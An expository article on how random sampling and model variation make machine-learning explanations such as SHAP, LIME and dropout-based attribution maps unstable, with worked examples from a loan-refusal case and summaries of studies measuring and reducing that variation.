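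The variance of KernelSHAP's estimates also falls in inverse proportion to the number of subsets drawn. Covert and Lee proved this for a modified version of the tool and relied on experiments for the original. A program can therefore measure the error during a run with little extra computation. It makes several small independent estimates, measures how much they differ, and scales that spread down to match the full number of subsets. If estimates from 100 subsets each have a standard deviation of 0.04, an estimate from 1,600 subsets should have one of about 0.01.

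### When to stop drawing

A program that can measure its error can keep drawing samples until the error is small enough. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation of any feature is below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest Shapley values. In the three-feature loan example, the values run from −0.10 to 0.25, so the limit would be 0.0035. The program can also use the limit to forecast the length of the run. If the current error is three times the limit, the whole run will take about nine times as many draws as the program has made so far.

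*shapr* (2025), which describes an explanation package for R and Python, adapts this rule to many cases at once. The package estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the subsets it has already drawn, and adds subsets until the error is low enough for the median case. This saves computation, but up to half of the cases can still have errors above the limit when the program stops, and a case like Alice's could be among them.

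A loan applicant usually sees a list of reasons rather than the numbers behind it, so a stopping rule for LIME should check whether the list is settled. LIME typically picks its features one at a time. At each step it adds the feature most correlated with the part of the model's output that the formula doesn't yet explain. Runs diverge when two candidates are almost tied. The tool in *S-LIME* therefore tests at each step whether the leader would probably win again in a rerun. It accepts the leader if

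$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2> Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ are the correlations of the leader and the runner-up, $n$ is the number of perturbed inputs, and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance that a single perturbed input contributes to the difference. $Z_\alpha$ sets the strictness of the test and is 1.645 for a 5% chance that a rerun reverses the order. The 2 accounts for sampling error in both the present run and the rerun.

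If the lead is too small to pass the test, the tool calculates how many inputs it needs and starts again. If the lead is half what the test requires, the tool needs four times as many inputs. If two features matter equally, the tool would run forever, so the user sets a maximum.

*S-LIME* compares 20 runs of this tool with 20 runs of ordinary LIME at 1,000 inputs each. For one case in the breast cancer data, LIME's runs had an average overlap of 0.61 for the top feature and 0.59 for the top five. S-LIME raised these to 1.0 and 0.85 with up to 10,000 inputs. The fifth feature still varied between runs because two features had almost the same effect. A harder test used a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements taken over 24 hours, or 600 features in total. For two patients, LIME's overlaps were between 0.17 and 0.37, while S-LIME's were between 0.78 and 1.0 with up to 100,000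 inputs.

Testing repeatedly until the result is favourable has a statistical cost. Each new look at the data is another chance for a false lead to pass, so the true error rate can exceed the stated one. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, avoid this in two ways. One of their tools uses a stricter test that remains valid however often the program looks. The other discards the draws for any two features it can't separate and makes a larger set of new draws for those two. For features $i$ and $j$ the number of new draws for each is

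$$n'=\left(\frac{Z}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)$$

where $\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j$ is the gap between their attributions, $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations of single draws, and $Z$ is 1.96 for a 5% error rate. Near-ties are very expensive under this formula. If both standard deviations were 0.1, a gap of 0.05 would take about 31 draws per feature. A gap of 0.005, which is the distance between Alice's median attributions for savings and the checking account, would take about 3,100.

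*SHAP@k* (2023) saves computation by identifying the top k features without ranking them. It draws samples only for the weakest feature in the top k and the strongest one outside it, and stops when their confidence intervals overlap by no more than a small tolerance.

Goldwasser and Hooker also used their tests to check finished explanations. They explained 30 cases from each of five datasets 50 times, and the rate of false confirmations stayed within the stated limit for every case. But the tests often confirmed little. On German Credit, they couldn't confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the applications at the 5% level. The tool with the stricter test failed to confirm the full order of the top five features on four of the five datasets, even with an allowed error rate of 20%. A bank that has to send a letter will find a "failed to verify" result inconvenient, but it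 at least learns that its list might change.

### Two stability indices for LIME

The simplest way to measure an explainer's variation is to run it several times. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) propose two scores, each from 0 to 100. One measures how well LIME's runs agree on which features matter, and the other measures how well they agree on how much those features matter.

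The Variables Stability Index measures how consistently repeated runs select the same features. For each pair of runs, it divides the number of features they share by the number each run selects, then averages over the pairs. Two lists of three features that have two in common score 67 out of 100, although their Jaccard overlap is only 0.5.

The Coefficients Stability Index measures how well the effect sizes agree across runs. Each run produces a 95% confidence interval for the coefficient of each feature it selects. For each feature, the index takes the pairs of runs that selected it and calculates the fraction whose intervals overlap. It then averages these fractions over features.

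In a test on 56,311 loan applications from Italian lenders, Visani and colleagues ran LIME ten times on one applicant whom a boosted-tree model had correctly rated a good payer. With well-chosen settings, both stability scores were high. With a poorly chosen kernel width and penalty on large coefficients, the runs produced completely different explanations and both scores were lower. Calculating the scores took about 11 seconds on a laptop, so computing time is not a good reason to skip the check.

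A high coefficient score does not show that the coefficients are precise. Two correct 95% intervals for the same coefficient overlap more than 99% of the time, whether they are narrow or wide. An explainer with very few samples could therefore score close to 100 even if its intervals are very wide and its coefficients vary greatly between runs. A low score means that the intervals are too narrow or that something other than ordinary sampling error is affecting the coefficients. To judge precision, a user has to look at the width of the intervals.

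### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack and colleagues built the error estimate into the explainer, so that a single run is enough. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP add an error term to the linear formula that LIME and KernelSHAP fit:

$$f(z)=\phi^{T}z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

As before, $f(z)$ is the model's output for an altered input $z$, $\phi$ contains the coefficients and $\pi_x(z)$ is the input's weight. The error $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the model's output and the linear formula's. It has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/\pi_x(z)$, so the formula has to fit more closely for inputs with larger weights.

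The Bayesian method starts with weak assumptions about $\phi$ and $\sigma^2$ and updates them with the model's outputs to produce a probability distribution for each coefficient. The distribution is centred on the ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP coefficient, and its spread gives a credible interval, a range that contains the coefficient with a stated probability if the assumptions hold. One example uses COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants were arrested again. The intervals overlapped with 100 altered inputs, so readers couldn't tell which feature mattered most, but with 2,000 they were narrow enough to show that it was the defendant being female.

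A 95% interval is useful only if it contains the right value about 95% of the time. Slack and colleagues computed such intervals from 100 altered inputs and checked them against reference values, the coefficients computed from 10,000. Across 13 sets of tabular and image data, BayesLIME's intervals contained the reference value 91% to 97% of the time. BayesSHAP's did so 88% to 98% of the time, with 88% and 90% on the two tabular datasets. These intervals cover only the error from limited sampling, not the error from fitting a linear formula to a curved model.

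The error term also makes it possible to predict the cost of a more precise explanation. The tool draws a small first batch and then calculates how many more draws it needs:

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{p\,(W/z)^2}-S$$

- $G$ is the number of further draws.
- $S$ is the number of draws in the first batch.
- $s^2$ is the average squared gap between the model's outputs and the linear formula in that batch, with each gap weighted by $\pi_x$.
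- $p$ is the average weight $\pi_x$ in the batch.
- $W$ is the precision the user wants.
- $z$ no longer stands for an input here. It is the multiplier for the chosen probability, 1.96 for 95%.

The 4 comes from assuming that each feature is present in half of the altered inputs, since a variable that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a variance of 1/4.

Suppose the first batch has 100 draws, with $s^2=0.05$ and $p=0.5$. For $W=0.1$, the fraction is $0.2/(0.5\times0.0510^2)$, or about 154, so the tool needs about 54 more draws. Making the estimate five times as precise, with $W=0.02$, raises the total 25-fold to about 3,842 draws, so the tool needs about 3,740 more after the first batch.

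Slack and colleagues describe $W$ as the maximum width of the interval, but in their formula it is half the width. The derivation sets $W/z$ equal to the standard deviation of the coefficient, so for a 95% interval $W$ is 1.96 standard deviations, which is the distance from the centre to one end. Someone who wants the whole interval to be 0.1 wide needs to enter 0.05, and would then need about 515 additional draws rather than 54.

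The number of draws needed varies widely from case to case. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the formula gave between 200 and 5,000 further draws at the loosest precision tested, and up to 20,000 at tighter ones. LIME's software uses a single default number for all cases, which wastes draws on some explanations and leaves others unreliable.

### Better draws instead of more

Since precision takes so many draws, several groups have tried to get more information from each one. The method that takes the least extra work is to draw subsets in pairs. Whenever the program draws a subset of features, it also uses the complement, which contains all the other features. In Covert and Lee's tests, KernelSHAP needed between 2.5 and 14 times as many draws without pairing as with it to reach the same accuracy, and about nine times as many on average. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate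 Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, choose subsets by leverage, a standard measure of how strongly one row of data can affect a regression's coefficients.

Choosing better subsets does not reduce the error from the background rows. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for reducing that error, called compress then explain (CTE). CTE uses the kernel thinning algorithm to pick a set of rows that together resemble the full dataset, instead of drawing 100 rows at random. In the paper's benchmarks, the explanations were more accurate and varied less than with random rows.

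For LIME, the choice is which altered inputs to run through the model. BayesLIME has an option that favours inputs whose outputs the current formula predicts with the least certainty. On pictures of French bulldogs, it settled within a couple of hundred model runs, while random selection took more than 1,000. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, object that this rule ignores how close a candidate is to the input under explanation, so it can spend draws on distant inputs that barely count in the fit. Their tool, EAGLE, picks the candidates with the highest value of

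$$\pi_x(z)\;z^{T}V z$$

where $V$ describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. The second factor is large for inputs that would reduce this uncertainty, and the first is large for inputs near the original. They show that this is the choice with the greatest expected gain in information at each step.

With 500 model runs per explanation, EAGLE's top-five lists had an average overlap of 0.78 to 0.86 between reruns on six datasets, against 0.62 to 0.77 for BayesLIME. EAGLE needed 310 to 390 runs to reduce the uncertainty as much as BayesLIME did with 500. This is a useful improvement, but reruns still disagreed often. Two lists of five that differ by one feature have an overlap of 0.67, so the overlap could average 0.8 even if most pairs differed. EAGLE also still follows the square-root rule, since the number of draws in its accuracy guarantee grows with the inverse square of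 the target error.

There are two reasons for caution about the comparison. First, it gives DLIME an overlap of only 0.12 to 0.41, although a tool that makes no random draws should score 1 on reruns. Either Chugh and colleagues used a different version of DLIME or something besides the explainer's draws changed between runs. Second, EAGLE is much slower than ordinary LIME. On the COMPAS data, EAGLE took 8.2 seconds per explanation, BayesLIME 14.6 and LIME 0.11. In the time EAGLE used for 500 well-chosen inputs, LIME could have processed tens of thousands of random ones. Careful selection makes sense when each run of the model is slow or costly, but for a small random forest it's probably better to draw more random inputs.

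### How much reruns disagree in practice

All these methods let users measure the error. The most detailed evidence on how large it is at ordinary settings comes from the study by Hwang and colleagues that produced Alice's two lists. They used four main datasets: German Credit, American census records on income, medical records on diabetes, and Give Me Some Credit, which covers 45,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom fell seriously behind on payments. On each dataset they trained five types of model: a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees, a simple neural network, and FT-Transformer, a more elaborate neural network for tabular data.

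They explained every case in a held-out test set five times, with 100 background rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. Separate seeds controlled the model's training and the explainer's choice of background rows, so they could vary one while holding the other fixed. Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than changing the explainer's seed did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. For a bank with plenty of training data, the explainer may therefore be the larger source of disagreement between explanations.

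The table shows how often two runs on the same FT-Transformer model and the same case put different features first.

| Dataset | Cases | Random background | CTE background |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 32.0% |

For about two-thirds of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit, the five runs with random backgrounds did not all give the same main reason. CTE helped there, but not on the two small datasets.

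The usual measure of distance showed almost none of this. It takes the difference between two runs for each feature, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. To decide what counts as a large distance, Hwang and colleagues simulated random explanations. For this measure, they twice split a total attribution of 0.4 among the features at random and computed the distance between the two results. Almost no pair of real explanations was further apart. For lists, they shuffled one ranking slightly in two different ways and compared the results. By this standard, the top three features differed too much in 49% of pairs on Give Me Some Credit, and in 24% to 30% on the other datasets (again with FT-Transformer and random backgrounds).

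The contrast between the two measures is real, but the references exaggerate it. Hwang and colleagues set both simulations to roughly match the variation they had observed, and present the results as yardsticks rather than statistical tests. The list reference is so low that replacing one feature in the top three always exceeds it, so the 49% is the share of pairs in which the top three changed at all. The distance reference is very lenient for Give Me Some Credit. Their formula gives a threshold of about 0.125 for ten features, while explanations with random backgrounds differed from those with the full background by 0.006 to 0.010 on average. Most of these borrowers are unlikely to default, so the attributions are probably small and close together, and a tiny error can change their order. The percentages for the leading feature don't depend on either reference.

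A bank can't use the model's confidence to decide which explanations to check. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (probability above 0.9 or below 0.1) with doubtful ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations generally varied more for the doubtful predictions, but they also varied a lot for many confident ones. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the confident predictions sometimes had the less stable explanations.

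Summarising the background with K-Means, which groups the training rows into 100 clusters and uses the centre of each, makes runs agree but changes the target quantity. On Give Me Some Credit, the resulting explanations were three to eight times further from the full-background values than explanations with random rows were. For the decision tree, the top three features differed from the full-background list in 89% of comparisons with K-Means, 16% with CTE and only 6% with random rows. A user who wants the values for the whole training set would get a wrong list almost every time and see no sign of it in reruns. (The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison, because some of the neural networks produced slightly different outputs in the full-background runs.)

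The study's main technical limit is that the explainer's seed didn't fully control KernelSHAP's choice of subsets. On German Credit, the two neural networks' top three features changed in about 9% to 13% of pairs even with all 790 training rows as the background. The problem shouldn't affect the KernelSHAP results for Give Me Some Credit, where the tool used every subset, so the disagreement over the leading feature on that dataset must come from the choice of 100 background rows.

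Raising the number of rows from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19%. By the square-root rule, 16 times as many rows should reduce the typical error to a quarter, but the features with the closest scores can still swap places. Sampling is still defensible in principle, but the official SHAP tutorials commonly use a single run with 100 rows. That falls short of what defenders of sampling promise, because the run reports no error and its error is often large enough to change the main reason a borrower receives.

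How far a lender can reduce the sampling error depends on how many people need an explanation. One run over the 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per borrower. If the time grows in proportion to the number of rows, using 1,600 rows would take under three minutes per borrower, and using all 36,000 training rows would take about an hour. A lender with one such machine couldn't spend an hour on every applicant, but it could for an applicant who appeals, and on this dataset the result would have no sampling error.

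## The case for reporting a distribution of explanations

People who favour reporting a distribution would explain many networks that fit the data and report how much the explanations vary, whereas defenders of determinism and of sampling both want to explain one model. Suppose the bank had trained its network twice with different seeds, and both networks were equally accurate and refused Alice. If one relied mostly on her savings and the other on her credit history, an exact explainer would give a different answer for each, with no sampling error in either. People who favour a distribution think either answer alone would mislead her, because the bank's data also supported the other.

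Statisticians use the term "Rashomon set" for the models whose accuracy is within a small tolerance of the best one. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out, even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of this set. Its own remedy is to constrain training so that fewer internal accounts remain possible. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that networks of nearly equal accuracy but different starting weights often had markedly different attributions. Including less accurate networks hardly changed how well the explanations agreed, so stricter accuracy requirements probably wouldn't eliminate the disagreement.

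*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares feature rankings only between models that make the same prediction. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the correlation between the two rankings fell below 0.5. Some of this disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of model, which a bank chooses deliberately, rather than from randomness in training.

A related argument applies even to a single fixed model. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that any explanation simpler than the model will show errors under some change in the mix of cases, and recommends using a set of explanations instead of one. The proof also applies to each explanation in the set, so the set helps only if its members fail on different cases.

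Variation between models is separate from the sampling error of the explainer, and Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, split the total variance of a feature's attribution $R_i$ accordingly:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_i)=\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(m_i(\theta)\big)+\mathbb E_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}_\xi(R_i\mid\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\xi$ is the explainer's random draws, and $m_i(\theta)$ is the feature's average attribution for one network. Suppose two networks are equally likely. Reruns of the explainer give the savings feature an attribution of 0.10 or 0.30 for the first network and 0.40 or 0.60 for the second, each half the time. The average attributions are 0.20 and 0.50, so the variance between networks is 0.0225. The variance within each network is 0.01, so the total variance is 0.0325.

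More draws per network would shrink the 0.01, and a deterministic explainer would remove it, but neither would affect the 0.0225. BayesLIME's intervals reflect only the 0.01. Anyone who runs a random explainer once per network sees only the total and can't tell how much comes from each source.

### Leaving dropout on

Training a hundred networks is expensive, so many researchers get the variation from a single network by using dropout. During training, dropout switches off a random selection of units at each step, which stops the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout also leaves it on when the network is in use, so each run goes through a different thinned network. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, turn this into an explanation as follows:

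1. Run the network $T$ times on the same input, with a new random selection of units switched off each time.
2. Apply an ordinary explainer, such as integrated gradients, to each run. This gives feature $i$ an attribution $e_i^{(t)}$ in run $t$.
3. Report the mean and the standard deviation for each feature:

$$\mu_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_i^{(t)},\qquad \sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(e_i^{(t)}-\mu_i\big)^2}$$

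An invented case with five runs shows what the standard deviation adds:

| Run | Savings | Loan size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.21 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| **Mean** | **0.20** | **0.20** |
| **Standard deviation** | **0.014** | **0.195** |

Every thinned network used savings to about the same extent, but loan size was the main reason in two runs, nearly irrelevant in one, and counted slightly in the applicant's favour in another. Reporting only the means would make the two features look equally important.

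Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro divide the standard deviation by the mean to get a coefficient of variation, $\sigma_i/\mu_i$, which is 0.07 for savings and 0.97 for loan size. This ratio can be misleading when the mean is close to zero. A feature with a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.01 would have a coefficient of 10, even though its attribution varies less than that of savings.

The spread can also help explain why a prediction is uncertain. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes this use and its conditions. One condition is that each run's attributions add up to that run's prediction. In the table, the totals range from 0.16 to 0.65, almost entirely because of loan size.

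Some of the early work came from medical imaging. *Uncertainty Modeling and Interpretability in Convolutional Neural Networks for Polyp Segmentation* (Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and Jenssen, 2018) used ten dropout runs to show where a network's outline of a colon polyp was uncertain. In one image, a network marked a polyp that wasn't there, and the runs varied widely along the ridge where the false polyp lay. The paper also used guided backpropagation, which traces only positive gradients back to the image, to show which pixels had influenced the network. But it made only one map of those pixels, so it measured the spread of the predictions and not yet that of the explanations.

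Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro combined the two, using small photographs, pictures of facial expressions and California house prices. They compared dropout with three other sources of variation, including ensembles of separately trained networks. Explanations from guided backpropagation varied little, but that could also happen if the method barely responded to the model. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) proposes tests of whether such spreads behave sensibly.

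### Drawing networks from a posterior

The Bayesian version starts from a probability distribution over all possible weights of the network, called the posterior. For weights $W$ and training data $D$ it is

$$p(W\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid W)\,p(W)}{p(D)}$$

so weights get more probability if they make the training data more likely and if they were plausible to begin with. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout is one approximation. Another is the Laplace approximation, a bell curve centred on the trained weights that is narrow in directions where a small change would quickly worsen the fit.

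*How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020) introduces B-LRP, a tool built on this idea. B-LRP draws perhaps 100 sets of weights from the approximate posterior and makes a heatmap for each with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network. For each pixel, it reports a chosen percentile of the 100 values. If a pixel is positive at the 5th percentile, about 95 of the 100 heatmaps mark it as evidence for the prediction. Pixels that only a few of the heatmaps mark as evidence can also be positive at the 95th percentile.

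In one example, a network labelled a photograph as a castle. Ordinary LRP marked both the castle and a lamppost as evidence for that label. At the 5th percentile, the castle's relevance was still positive but the lamppost's was negative, so at least some of the sampled networks did not use the lamppost as evidence.

Bykov and colleagues then tested how well the maps identified important pixels by replacing the highest-ranked pixels in each map with random values and measuring how quickly the score for the correct class fell. On 1,000 handwritten digits and 300 photographs, the 5th percentile did better than ordinary LRP, especially among the first 12% of pixels they replaced. The 50th percentile looked almost the same as ordinary LRP on the digits.

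A later version, *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021), calls the 5th percentile the intersection (what nearly all the sampled networks use) and the 95th percentile the union (what any sizeable minority uses). The researchers placed handwritten digits on unrelated photographic backgrounds, so they knew the evidence should lie on the digit. The table shows the average share of positive relevance that fell on the digit in 10,000 test images, for each of three ways of obtaining the 100 networks.

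| Map | Dropout | Laplace | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.918 | 0.846 | n/a |
| Average | 0.914 | 0.851 | 0.936 |
| Intersection | 0.988 | 0.783 | 1.000 |
| Union | 0.870 | 0.700 | 0.774 |

The intersection did best with dropout and the ensemble, but with Laplace it did worse than the single network. Its Laplace scores had a standard deviation of 0.41, about what one would expect if a fifth of the images scored 0 and the rest close to 1. The networks probably agreed on no positive pixels in those images, so the intersection map contained no evidence.

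A second measure, the AUC, is the chance that a random pixel on the digit gets a higher value than a random background pixel. The union scored 0.86 to 0.88, but the intersection scored 0.15 to 0.17, far below the 0.5 expected from random maps. Attributions probably varied more in both directions on the digit than on the background, which would raise the 95th percentile there and lower the 5th. Some of the union's high score may therefore come from finding the pixels whose attributions varied most, whether or not those pixels supported the prediction.

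Bykov and colleagues suggest that doctors could use the intersection map to find the tissue most likely to be cancerous and the union map for screening, where missing a tumour is the worse error. On images of lung tissue, the union located cancer cells with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for the single network and 0.61 for the intersection. Scores varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of about 0.17.

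A persuasive example is a network that had learned to recognise horses partly from a watermark on the photographs. An auditor who saw the watermark highlighted in a single heatmap might dismiss it as noise. But the watermark was still highlighted at the 5th percentile of the heatmaps from the sampled networks, so about 95% of those networks relied on it.

Percentile maps can hide alternative explanations because they treat each pixel separately. Suppose half of the sampled networks recognise a horse by its head and the other half by the watermark. The intersection would show neither, and the union would show both, although each network uses only one. To find such alternatives, Bykov and colleagues group similar heatmaps and show each group's average and size. For a picture of trousers, a dropout network's heatmaps fell into seven groups.

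### Tests on electrical signals

Recent successors study faults in power grids, where researchers can generate a signal and know exactly which part is disturbed. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, start with a neural network already in service and draw 100 variants from a Laplace approximation. They explain each variant by occlusion, which blanks out one short stretch of the signal at a time and records how far the predicted probability falls. In one example, three variants correctly identified a signal with both a flicker and a sag (a drop in voltage), but their explanations differed on whether the flicker, the sag or both drove the decision.

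In the single network's map, 67.1% of the relevance fell on the disturbed part of the signal, compared with 69.1% in the 5th-percentile map. The gain was much larger for some faults, such as swells (rises in voltage), where the share rose from 45% to 61%. For interruptions, the share fell from 34% to 32%, because the voltage is already close to zero and blanking it out changes little.

Dropout and an ensemble of five networks both did worse than the single network, with shares of 62% to 65%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the Laplace variants stay close to the deployed network, while separately trained networks use different parts of the signal and blur the combined map. However, *A Unified Framework* used a lighter network and got better results from averaging an ensemble's maps than from a single map. The best way to sample networks seems to depend on the network and on how one summarises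 the maps.

The width of the Laplace distribution depends on tuning as well as on the data. Chen and colleagues multiplied the measured curvature by $10^{11}$, a value they chose so that the sampled networks would match the original network's accuracy and confidence. An explanation with 100 variants took 12.8 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.13 seconds for a single map.

### Variational methods that return one answer

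A variational method replaces a quantity that is too hard to compute with the best approximation from a simpler family. Dropout can approximate the posterior over weights in this way. Two well-known explanation tools are also variational, but they use randomness to search for a single explanation.

L2X, which Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning to Explain*, trains a selector network to pick $k$ features for each input. It aims for

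$$\max_{\mathcal E}\; I(X_S;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad S\sim\mathcal E(X)$$

where $\mathcal E$ is the selector, $X_S$ is the features it picks and $Y$ is the model's output. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing those features reduces the uncertainty about the output. It is too hard to compute directly, so L2X trains a second network to predict the model's output from the selected features, and maximises

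$$\max_{\theta,\alpha}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_y P_m(y\mid X)\,\log g_\alpha\big(V\odot X,\;y\big)\Big]$$

Here $P_m(y\mid X)$ is the probability the model gives to output $y$, $g_\alpha$ is the second network's estimate of it, and $V$ is a mask from the selector, whose weights are $\theta$. Multiplying the input by the mask keeps some features and suppresses others. The selector does well if the second network can predict the model's output from what remains.

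The mask is random during training. A strict choice between keeping and dropping a feature provides no gradient for training, so L2X uses values between 0 and 1 and adds random noise to the selector's scores. Suppose $k$ is 1 and the selector gives payment history a probability of 0.5, savings 0.3 and loan size 0.2. In about 30% of training draws, the mask mostly keeps savings, which lets the selector learn how useful savings are. When L2X explains a real case, it adds no noise and picks the highest-scoring feature, so the explanation for this applicant is always payment history.

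"Learning to Explain", the paper that introduced L2X, proves that an ideal selector would put all its probability on the most informative set of features for each input. Training is meant to move all the probability onto that set, so the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 shouldn't be read as the shares of plausible explanations.

The information-bottleneck method of Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, adds noise inside the model and finds out how much each place can bear. It takes the activations $R$ at one layer and mixes them with random noise $\epsilon$ that has the same mean and variance:

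$$Z=\lambda R+(1-\lambda)\epsilon$$

Each place in the layer has its own $\lambda$, from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all signal). The method looks for the values that minimise

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{CE}+\beta\,\mathcal L_I,\qquad \mathcal L_I=\mathbb E_R\big[D_{KL}\big(P(Z\mid R)\,\|\,Q(Z)\big)\big]$$

The first term, $\mathcal L_{CE}$, is large when the noise makes the model classify the image wrongly. The second is an upper bound on the information that still gets through. Its $D_{KL}$ measures how far the mixture for this image, $P(Z\mid R)$, is from pure noise, $Q(Z)$. $\beta$ sets how strongly the method favours adding noise. The result is the noisiest version of the layer that still supports the classification.

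The heatmap shows how many bits of information are left at each place. If an activation is one standard deviation from its mean, an equal mix of signal and noise carries about 0.64 bits, a mix with 90% signal carries about 3.2, and pure noise carries none. Because the method overestimates the information, Schulz and colleagues can guarantee that the model doesn't need an area that scores zero, though the model might still use that area when no noise is added.

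In one version of the method, the program fits $\lambda$ separately for each image in ten steps, with ten noisy copies per step. A different random seed could therefore change the heatmap slightly. In the other version, a second network, trained on the whole training set, predicts $\lambda$ and produces a heatmap without any random draws.

| Tool | Random during training or fitting | Random when explaining a case | Output |
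|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | units switched off in the model | units switched off in the model | distribution |
| B-LRP with Laplace | only the model's ordinary training | the network's weights | distribution, shown as percentiles |
| L2X | the feature mask | nothing | one list |
| Information bottleneck, fitted per image | nothing in advance | noise in the activations | one heatmap |
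| Information bottleneck, trained on all images | noise in the activations | nothing | one heatmap |

### Networks that nobody uses

The main objection to dropout explanations is that they describe the wrong network. As the *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains, a network in ordinary use has all its units on. The bank's network gave Alice 0.94 with every unit on. Some of the thinned networks might have approved her loan, but their reasons are not obviously relevant to why the bank refused her. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues more generally that an explanation should depend on the specific model in use and reveal how that model differs from other equally accurate ones.

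Changing the dropout rate can change the spread of attributions without changing the deployed network's attribution. Suppose a small network passes savings through two identical units and adds half of each, so that savings gets an attribution of exactly 1 in the deployed network. With a dropout rate of 50%, the program doubles the output of the units that stay on to compensate for the missing ones. Savings then gets 2 if both units stay on, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does. The mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is 0.71. With the same weights and a rate of 10%, the standard deviation is 0.24.

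Defenders reply that the thinned networks represent uncertainty about the weights. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that training a network with dropout before every weight layer is mathematically equivalent to approximating a deep Gaussian process, a type of Bayesian model. On this view, each thinned network is a sample from the weights that the training data leave plausible, and the spread of explanations across these networks shows how far the data determine the explanation.

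This is a good reply to a developer who wants to know whether another network trained on the same data would produce its outputs for similar reasons. It doesn't help Alice if she wants to know why this network refused her. Even for the developer, it works only if dropout approximates the posterior well, which is doubtful for several reasons.

Many networks don't meet Gal and Ghahramani's condition. VGG16, the network in the castle example, normally has dropout in only two layers, both near its output. Its 13 convolutional layers, which detect shapes and textures, are the same in every sample, so the spread leaves out uncertainty about what those layers have learned.

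Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the approximation itself. In their analysis, dropout either keeps a trained weight or sets it to zero, so a model with ten weights has only 1,024 possible versions. None of these was the true model in their example, so dropout gave the true model zero probability. Even a smooth distribution gives zero probability to any exact setting, although it can put plenty nearby. The more serious problem is that all 1,024 versions come from one set of trained weights and a dropout rate that the user picks. Dropout produces separate clusters of models even when the true posterior has a single peak, so some of the seven groups of trouser explanations could be products of dropout rather than strategies that the data support.

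The approximation can also fail where uncertainty matters most. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted simple curves to data with a gap in the middle. The spread of predictions from two standard Bayesian methods widened inside the gap, as it should, but dropout's spread stayed about the same everywhere. Combining dropout networks trained from different seeds gave a more sensible pattern, but required training several networks. These were small experiments on predictions. Dropout explanations come from the same thinned networks, though, so a bank should not assume that the spread of explanations will widen for an unusual applicant.

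The objection is weaker for methods that stay close to the deployed network. In the power-grid experiments, Chen and colleagues deleted the parts of each signal that a map ranked highest and tracked the classifier's confidence. The average Laplace map scored 0.263, against 0.294 for the single network's own map (lower is better). But the single map better ranked stretches of the signal by how much the prediction fell when each was blanked out alone, with a correlation of 0.22 against 0.16. So a distribution may help describe the deployed network in some respects, but it doesn't replace that network's own explanation.

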